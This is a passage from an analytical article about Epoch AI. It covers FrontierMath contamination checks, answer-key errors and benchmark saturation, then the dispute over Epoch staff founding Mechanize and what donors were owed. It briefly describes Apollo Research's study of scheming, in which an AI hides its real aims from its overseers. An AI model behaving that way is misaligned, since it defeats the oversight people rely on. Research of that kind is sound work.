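| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Only the last row fits the suspicion, and its 10-point gap is smaller than the roughly 15 points that would stand out at a score near 50%. On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never received. Epoch AI found "no evidence of over-fitting" in GPT-5.2 Pro's result, where over-fitting means learning particular test problems instead of general skill.

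That conclusion is fair, but the gaps on Tier 4 are suspiciously large in the other direction. An exact test, which is more reliable than the formula above for such small groups, puts the probability of getting gaps at least as large by chance at about 3% for GPT-5.2 Pro and 7% for GPT-5.4 Pro. The held-out problems may be easier for AI models. If so, the comparison is weaker than it looks, because the difference in difficulty could hide a benefit from having the solutions.

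Epoch could check this with models from companies that have none of the solutions. If Claude or Gemini also did 30 points better on the held-out problems, the difference would come from the problems. If their gap were much larger than the gap for OpenAI's models, access to the solutions might be helping OpenAI after all. Epoch tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy alongside GPT-5 Pro, but its post gave the split only for GPT-5 Pro. Epoch already has the other results, so publishing them would take little work.

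The overall scores of OpenAI's rivals are some reassurance, because they show that a top score doesn't require access to the solutions. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think finished one problem behind GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 88%, against about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

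A holdout set is much better at detecting whether a model was trained on the data than at detecting subtler uses, such as choosing which version of a model to release. Suppose OpenAI had ten versions of a model, all with a true score of 25%, and released the one that scored highest on the 237 problems in Tiers 1–3 whose solutions it has. Luck alone would move each version's score by about 2.8 points, so the best of the ten would look about 4 points better than it is, and a holdout test would almost certainly miss the difference.

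If some versions really are better at mathematics, the one OpenAI picks will also do better on the held-out problems. A holdout test can therefore show that a score is inflated, but not whether access helped a company build a better model.

The held-out questions are also hard to keep secret, because testing a model requires showing them to it. Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so the questions passed through OpenAI's systems, though the solutions did not. There is no evidence that OpenAI used the questions. Epoch was more careful with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, which it ran through another company's servers for data security.

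### Errors in the problems

At FrontierMath's launch, Besiroglu and colleagues reported Epoch's first estimate of the benchmark's error rate, 1 in 20, which was far too low. On 11 May 2026, Epoch announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. It released version 2 of the benchmark on 12 June, after a human review.

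| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

If most of these errors were already there in 2024, expert reviewers had missed the great majority of them. Such errors are easy to miss because a reviewer can confirm that a problem is sensible and the method sound without redoing days of calculation, in which one slip makes the final number wrong. Bogaart and colleagues described the errors as "small but critical".

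Three errors that Epoch fixed in January 2026 show what can go wrong. The grading program for one Tier 4 problem was faulty, so five OpenAI models got no credit for correct answers. A single problem moves a Tier 4 score by two points. Another problem was misstated, so Epoch corrected it and ran the stronger models again. The third error was in a public sample problem. Several models had correctly solved the question as written, but the author had meant to ask a different one.

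The errors also made the benchmark look harder than it was. By October 2025, models had collectively solved 57% of FrontierMath's problems at least once, and Epoch AI argued that this total would probably level off below 70% for the models of the time. The audit later found no error in 58% of the problems. The two figures are close partly by coincidence, since models could sometimes match the recorded answer to a flawed problem and had not solved some of the sound ones. Even so, wrong answers in the answer key probably accounted for much of the apparent ceiling.

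Bogaart and colleagues reported that every model scored higher on version 2 and that the rankings stayed similar, as one would expect if the errors affected all models about equally. Old comparisons between models are therefore still mostly valid, but the old percentages are not, and a trend line from version 1 to version 2 would be misleading. The Decoder compared Fable 5's 88% on the new Tier 4 with a score below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 from early 2026, before the correction. Fable 5 solved 36 of the 41 non-public problems. If those 36 included all 12 corrected problems, and version 1 would have marked all 12 wrong, Fable 5 would have scored only 24 out of 48, or 50%, on version 1. Most of the improvement is still real, but the correction could account for a large part of it.

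Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the client for a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026, presumably this one. OpenAI owns at least the original 300 problems and had a legitimate reason to want them fixed. The result did not obviously favour OpenAI, since an Anthropic model scored highest. But the payment gives outsiders reason to ask how the audit worked, particularly how reviewers chose which problems to examine. If they focused on problems that strong models had failed, they would have found many answers wrongly marked incorrect and few wrongly marked correct. The new scores would then be slightly too high. Checking a random sample of the problems that nobody flagged would show whether this happened.

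A correct answer doesn't always show the skill the problem's author meant to test. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Epoch allows web searches, and looking up earlier work is a normal part of research. Jay Pantone, who wrote two other Tier 4 problems, accepted GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions as valid but noted that both used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended.

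### Saturation and the move to unsolved problems

Less than two years after FrontierMath's launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 98% on Tier 4 for that model, which on version 2 means missing one of 41 problems. The benchmark can still separate weaker models, but it can't rank the leaders. Comparing scores on holdout and non-holdout problems is also useless at this level, because a single miss creates a gap between the two groups whichever one it falls in.

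Epoch AI's *AI in math* summarizes a May 2026 argument by Epoch's Greg Burnham that new reasoning benchmarks would have to give up at least one of four convenient features of earlier ones: they used only text, took little time, were easy to grade and covered tasks that human experts still did better than AI. FrontierMath: Open Problems gives up the last of these, since experts had also failed to solve its problems.

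A verifier must be able to check every solution, so the benchmark leans towards combinatorics and number theory and leaves out most questions that need a long written proof. Its editors sort problems into four levels, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough", by how much mathematicians would care about a solution. Epoch normally gives each leading model four attempts at each problem.

Epoch AI gives no percentage score because it retires a problem once AI solves it. A percentage would also be hard to interpret, because Epoch thinks that at least 10% of the problems, and probably fewer than 40%, have no solution that a verifier could accept. The object needed to solve a problem may not exist, or it may be too big to check.

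AI has already contributed to several solutions:

- The first to fall was a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and failed to prove, as Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced. It was in the lowest of the four levels. Epoch later dropped it from the benchmark, having decided that it wasn't notable enough.
- In August 2026 Huang and colleagues found the polynomial of degree 23 with the required symmetry. They had worked with AI, and one of them said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. Epoch first credited humans alone.
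- The same month, an Anthropic researcher reported a Hadamard matrix of order 668, crediting three people and Claude. This is a square grid of 668 rows and columns, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Epoch provisionally credited AI.

Verifying a solution in these cases doesn't show whether a person or an AI had the ideas, a problem the original FrontierMath never had. In September Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, and advised anyone who needs a yes-or-no count to treat them as AI solutions. This is defensible, but it makes the count depend on a judgement about what people could have done without AI, and Epoch relies heavily on the solvers' own accounts.

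In July Epoch removed two problems because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. In September it removed another because it was no longer confident that a small enough counterexample existed.

FrontierMath Erdős avoids some of these difficulties. A model has to prove or disprove each of 68 conjectures in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so there is no secret answer key to leak. The main remaining risk is that a conjecture was mistranslated into Lean, because a model could then prove something easier than Erdős's question. AI translated 18 of the conjectures for Epoch, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who chose the problems, checked those translations.

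The fixed list also lets Epoch measure what share of the problems a model solves. AI companies announce the famous problems their models solve but seldom reveal how many the models attempted, and Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) argued in *FrontierMath Erdős* that such demonstrations fall short of a systematic study. Epoch gives each model one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The model works offline with a library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

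GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%) at launch in September 2026, and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more. Its two successful disproofs of problem 1 cost $405 and $1,384, so the official limit would have stopped both. As with o3, the result depends heavily on how much computing the tester allows.

Writing a proof in Lean takes extra work. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. A model could therefore find a proof but use up its budget before finishing the Lean version, so a low score may understate its mathematical ability.

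Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Those proofs may enter the training data of later models. Epoch addresses this by excluding any problem solved before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest. For a model trained on data up to the end of October, at most 51 problems would remain.

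## The staff who left to found Mechanize

On 17 April 2025 Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, and two of its researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize, a company that would work towards "the full automation of the economy". The news angered people who had seen Epoch as part of the effort to make AI safe. To them, it looked as if donors worried about AI had supported people who now wanted to speed it up.

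Published counts of the departures differ. Three people signed Mechanize's launch announcement, and *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) named the same three. But Sevilla wrote for Epoch AI in June 2025 that Besiroglu and "three other employees" had left to create the company, which makes four. Unless he miscounted, Sevilla was probably including someone who joined the three founders as an employee. Barnett had already left Epoch when the announcement came out, but Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for about another month.

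### A bet on ordinary work

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expected most of AI's economic value to come from automating ordinary jobs. They contrasted this with "geniuses in a data center", an allusion to the idea, popularised by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, of AI systems that do the work of brilliant scientists. To show how much money was at stake, they noted that workers earn a total of about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide.

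Total wages overstate what sellers of AI could earn. If several companies offered AI that could do the same job, competition would push its price well below the old wage, and customers would keep much of the saving. But 1% of the US total is $180 billion a year, so the bet could pay off even if the founders were far off.

In the founders' view, the AI models of early 2025 couldn't do most of this work because they were unreliable and lost their way in long tasks. Mechanize would help AI companies fix this with reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic grading. For a programming job, the training works like this:

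1. The model starts in a copy of a software project, with a task such as adding a feature or finding a bug.
2. It works on the task with the tools a programmer would use.
3. A grading program checks the result and gives it a score.
4. The training program uses the score as a reward, which makes the model more likely to repeat what worked.

Mechanize builds environments for training AI agents and sells them to leading AI companies, which do the training. It started with software engineering, but its founders also wanted to simulate whole digital offices, with email, chat and browsers. Besiroglu likened this to making "a very boring video game", according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. Barnett thought it could take 10 to 20 years to train AI to do any computer-based job, while Besiroglu and Erdil thought 20 to 30.

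Besiroglu argued that wages would rise because people would become more valuable in roles that AI couldn't fill. This is hard to reconcile with a plan to automate everything, since success would leave few such roles. He added that people also get income from rents, dividends and welfare payments. However, many workers own little and would depend on the government. The founders supported ideas such as a universal basic income but had no concrete plan for the transition.

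### From launch to the Google deal

Mechanize's first investors included Nat Friedman, who had paid for the FrontierMath pilot, and Daniel Gross, who often invests with him. The others were Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas and Marcus Abramovitch. In a later job advertisement, Mechanize also listed Jeff Dean, a senior Google scientist, among its backers.

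By September 2025 Mechanize was working with Anthropic, according to two sources cited in TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on environments to train AI agents* (2025). Barnett said the company aimed to supply a few robust environments, unlike larger data firms that made many simple ones. It offered software engineers $500,000 a year to build them, about twice Epoch's total spending per full-time employee that year.

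In April 2026 Mechanize raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*. That valuation was based on the sale of less than 2% of the company. In May Mechanize released GBA Eval, a test in which an AI agent has 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch, meaning software that lets a computer run the console's programs.

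*Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reported in August that Google and Mechanize were discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, three times the April valuation. Under the proposed terms, Mechanize would keep its technology and Google would get a non-exclusive licence and hire some of the staff, according to 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), which is based on Business Insider's coverage. Google had completed a deal for Mechanize's staff by 12 September. Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed that he had been at Google DeepMind since August, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026).

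Epoch's former associate director now works for Google DeepMind, an Epoch client whose models Epoch also ranks. There is no sign that he has influenced those rankings, but Epoch could mention the connection when it publishes work that Google DeepMind has paid for.

### The critics' argument

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, called Besiroglu a "traitor". Dyos also quoted a user on X who took the news as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had fed directly into work on the most advanced models. Epoch had reposted the founders' announcement and wished them luck, which some critics read as tacit approval.

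Put together, the critics' argument has five steps:

1. Donors paid Epoch with money meant to reduce the risks of AI.
2. That money built skills, a reputation or materials that Mechanize now uses.
3. Mechanize speeds up AI development.
4. Faster development makes a catastrophe more likely.
5. So someone failed in a duty to the donors.

The last step requires a further premise, that people who accept money for a purpose must not later work against it. Few employees would accept that rule for all cases. It is more plausible for someone who used a charity's property or won a grant by giving a false impression of their aims.

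### What the donors paid for

Open Philanthropy funded Epoch from its programme on the risks of advanced AI. Epoch had also raised money and advertised jobs on an online forum for effective altruists, many of whom worry about those risks, so readers there understandably assumed that Epoch shared their aims.

Epoch's defenders replied that it had never called itself a safety group. It had offered to provide information on how AI was developing, which is useful to people who want to slow AI down or build it faster. The funder also got the databases and reports it had paid for.

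The critics are right that the money came from a budget for reducing risk, and the other side is right that it paid for research. A donor can believe that better information reduces risk even if the researchers never promised to spend their careers reducing it. The critics' case would be much stronger if they had produced a proposal in which Epoch made that promise, but none of them did.

### What Mechanize got from Epoch

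The founders took skills and a reputation with them. They had spent years studying how AI improves and what limits it, and investors had reason to value that. While they were at Epoch, its newsletter published an essay arguing that most of AI's value would come from broad automation, which is also Mechanize's central idea. Epoch's donors therefore helped pay for the thinking behind the company, at least through the founders' salaries.

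Epoch published that thinking, though, so any competitor could use it too. The critics would have had a stronger complaint if the founders had taken something private, such as unpublished tasks or grading software. Sevilla disclosed in June 2025 that Epoch AI had piloted benchmarks on software engineering and remote work, which are close to what Mechanize set out to build. The overlap is a good reason to ask who owned the pilots and whether anyone reused them, but it isn't evidence that anyone did.

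One online critic claimed that Open Philanthropy had in effect funded Mechanize, then agreed to correct this after finding no support for it. The critic still thought it likely that grant-funded salaries had covered some early work on the company. This is possible, because two of the founders were still at Epoch when they announced Mechanize and had already found investors. But they could have prepared in their own time, and nobody has shown that the grants paid for the work.

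Another commentator had wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay for Epoch's benchmarks. Sevilla gave the general rule that when staff want to make money from work they did at Epoch, it "might negotiate deals with them at a fair price", with its mission as the priority. He did not say whether the two organisations had made any deal. A fair price would compensate Epoch but would not address the critics' main concern, which was what Mechanize would do with the material.

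### Whether Mechanize speeds up AI

In April 2025, Mechanize's defenders could reasonably answer critics that most start-ups with enormous ambitions fail. Some asked why Mechanize should worry anybody more than the many other companies trying to automate work.

That answer is much weaker now, because Mechanize sold its environments to the companies that build the most advanced models, and Google was willing to discuss paying more than $1.5 billion for a licence and some of its staff. Google is unlikely to have considered that price if it thought the work made no difference to its models.

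Mechanize's effect on the pace of AI progress is harder to estimate. In Epoch's newsletter, Barber and Denain described reinforcement-learning environments as central to how the leading companies train their models. They cited a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on these environments over a year. With budgets of that size, AI companies would have bought environments from other suppliers or built their own, so Mechanize's effect is only the difference between its environments and those replacements.

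The effect of the Google deal is also unclear, because Google wanted to catch up with its competitors in coding, and catching up doesn't necessarily advance the best models. It could still make the race closer, which would leave the leaders less room to slow down for safety. Mechanize has probably sped up AI somewhat, but nobody outside the companies can estimate well by how much.

### Whether faster development is more dangerous

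People who want to slow AI down argue that researchers need time to learn how to control very capable systems, and that governments need time to pass laws. If AI companies build those systems sooner, both groups have less time.

The Mechanize founders had long doubted the standard arguments that AI will escape human control. They also saw delay as harmful, because people would wait longer for higher living standards and new goods. One investor in Mechanize argued that the real danger came from building super-intelligent researchers, as other companies were trying to do, and that useful office software was much less worrying.

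That distinction is hard to maintain for a company that starts with software engineering. Much AI research consists of writing code and running experiments, so an environment that trains a model to program better probably also makes it better at AI research.

Another objection applies even if AI never turns violent. People with power have a reason to trade with everyone else because they need their work. If machines could do all of that work, the reason would disappear, and people who owned little would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines, or of the machines themselves. Full automation would therefore make it more important that AI systems have good aims. Barnett's defence, that a richer society outweighs the harm from lost jobs, assumes that people without jobs would get a share of the wealth.

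None of this shows how large the risk is. But a donor who already believed that faster AI was dangerous had good reason to regret what the founders did next, whether or not anyone had wronged the donor.

### Who might have failed the donors

The founders are the obvious people to blame, but they had been open about their opinions. Barnett had argued with AI safety researchers online for years, and Erdil and Besiroglu had explained on a podcast, before Mechanize launched, why they disagreed with those researchers. A funder that wanted staff who shared its fears could easily have learned the founders' views and asked for assurances.

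This is a good defence against a charge of deceit, but someone who knows what a researcher believes from following their arguments may still have no idea that the researcher is about to start a company. There is no public record of when the founders told Epoch or its funder about their plans.

Besiroglu had a particular responsibility because a corporate filing from December 2024 listed him as Epoch's chief executive. Under US law, a charity's officers owe it a duty of loyalty, which can stop them from taking a business opportunity that belongs to the charity. He owed that duty to Epoch, which publicly wished him well, and nothing published suggests that he breached it.

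Epoch's leaders might also be blamed, since they chose the staff and the projects, but a research group can't promise what its employees will do after they leave. Epoch would have failed its donors if it had given Mechanize private material for free or kept quiet about a change in its own purpose.

That second possibility raised the question of refunds. One commenter noted that in early 2023 Epoch had sought money to cover its work until September 2025, and asked what should happen to unspent grants if a group's views changed. By analogy, the commenter said, a progressive advocacy group that moved to the moderate left shouldn't pay for its new campaigns with progressives' donations. Others asked how far this principle would extend, and whether 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that had recently shifted its focus to AI, should also repay its donors.

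The comparison with the advocacy group is too harsh on Epoch, as the commenter partly conceded. Donors to an advocacy group pay for it to promote a position, so they no longer get what they paid for when that position changes. Epoch's donors were still getting the same kind of research, including data and forecasts. If Epoch had spent the grant evenly over the two years from October 2023, a little under a quarter would have remained when the founders announced Mechanize. A refund would make sense if Epoch had stopped that research or dropped the questions the grant was meant to answer. Epoch could tell the funder about a smaller change and let it decide whether to ask for the money back.

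Open Philanthropy might also have made a mistake by giving Epoch general support without asking what the group's senior staff wanted. It doesn't seem to have responded publicly to the dispute, but it continued to fund Epoch. Epoch dates one large general grant to the month of the Mechanize announcement, though Open Philanthropy could have agreed to it earlier. Under its new name, the funder made its largest grant to Epoch in October 2026, so it evidently still valued the research. That doesn't imply that it approved of Mechanize, and it doesn't appear on Mechanize's published lists of investors.

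### The founder who went the other way

Marius Hobbhahn, another of Epoch's seven founders, left to create Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Apollo studies scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from the people overseeing it, and ways to test and control such systems. Hobbhahn also left with skills and a reputation he had gained at Epoch, but his departure caused no comparable complaint about misused donations.

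Some of Epoch's defenders took this kind of difference to mean that the talk of betrayal was really a disagreement about AI. If it is wrong to start an organisation with experience that a grant paid for, then Hobbhahn was as much at fault as Besiroglu, which hardly anyone believes.

The critics can answer that Apollo's work serves the purpose of Open Philanthropy's funding while Mechanize's may undermine it, so a donor could consistently welcome one and object to the other. This explains the donor's disappointment but doesn't create an obligation. To show that the Mechanize founders had one, the critics would need evidence of an agreement, a misleading statement or a misuse of Epoch's property, and they have presented none.

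The two cases also matter to a funder assessing what a grant to Epoch achieves, because some of the effect comes through the people Epoch trains, and they have gone in opposite directions. Anyone who counts Apollo as a benefit of funding Epoch should also count Mechanize, as a benefit or a harm depending on their view of AI.

### Sevilla's opinions and Epoch's policy

The dispute soon spread to Sevilla, who stayed at Epoch. In a series of posts on X in April 2025, he set out his personal beliefs about AI:

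- He thought there was an even chance of almost full automation of society by 2045, with large benefits by 2030.
- He put the chance that AI turns out bad for humanity overall at 15%.
- He was not very worried about a violent takeover by AI. He worried more about concentrated power and about people gradually losing influence as AI took over more of society.
- He opposed export controls and treating AI like military technology.
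- On balance, he supported faster development, so that people could benefit earlier.

He gave a personal reason for the last of these. Some of his older relatives might live much better if rapid growth came in 10 years instead of 20, and he would not endanger his family or the current generation for a small reduction in long-term risk. He wouldn't wait 100 years even to cut the risk from 15% to 1%, because everyone he knew would probably be dead by then. He said he would seriously consider waiting if it made the risk 100 times smaller, and that it wasn't his place to make such a decision alone.

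Some critics called this selfish, and one argued that people whose work on AI could affect everyone should be as impartial as politicians. But Sevilla could not bring AI's benefits to his relatives without also bringing them to millions of others. He was really giving more weight to people alive today than to future generations. Many people do the same, though on this he seriously disagrees with a funder that worries about human extinction.

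Sevilla insisted these were his own views. He said he had helped start Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. His colleagues held a range of opinions, which he thought helped Epoch work out what would happen. He also pointed out that AI 2027, a scenario whose perspective he disagreed with, relied heavily on Epoch's work.

Seven weeks after the Mechanize announcement, Epoch AI published Sevilla's fuller account of its neutrality on whether advancing AI is good. Epoch encourages staff to give their personal opinions in public. It also accepts that some will leave to start organisations based on very different beliefs, and Sevilla gave Apollo and Mechanize as examples. Epoch is happy to employ such people while their work fits its mission and to part ways when it no longer does.

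The policy is consistent, and it explains why Epoch could congratulate the Mechanize founders without endorsing them. But it came too late to guide anyone who had funded or joined Epoch before 2025. The director's opinions also still matter, because Sevilla helps decide which questions Epoch studies. Several of these, such as how many chips reach China or how many developers a compute threshold would cover, bear on policies he has views about. Readers can check Epoch's published data for errors, but they will find it harder to notice questions Epoch never asked. The best safeguard is for people with different views, including some on the board, to have a real say in choosing the questions.

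### What to settle in advance

Much of the dispute came from questions that a funder and a director could have answered in writing years earlier. A grant agreement can specify what the money is for and whether the recipient is neutral about the speed of AI progress. It can also require the recipient to tell the funder if its purpose changes, and set out what happens to unspent money if the funder objects. A funder that wants the recipient to employ only people who share its concerns should say so before awarding the grant, although everyone else would then find the research less credible.

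Rules on ownership need more detail than a promise to negotiate a fair price. Employment contracts can specify who owns unpublished benchmarks, code and client information, and who must approve a sale. If a senior manager wants to buy any of these, directors with no stake in the new company should set the price. Epoch could also publish the material, so that former staff get no advantage over anyone else.

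Outside work is hardest to manage in the months before someone leaves. California, where both Epoch and Mechanize have offices, bans most agreements not to compete with a former employer. An employer there can still require current staff to tell it when they start planning a company or seeking investment. It can then move them off related projects and limit their access to private data while they finish their other work. Such a rule would have mattered for Besiroglu and Erdil, who expected to stay at Epoch for about a month after announcing Mechanize.

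A director can also agree to tell major funders before a senior departure becomes public, and to publish a short statement the same day. Epoch's statement could have said whether it owned any of Mechanize or had sold or licensed anything to the company, and what the two remaining founders would work on until they left. Critics would still have disliked Mechanize, but they wouldn't have had to guess about its ties to Epoch.
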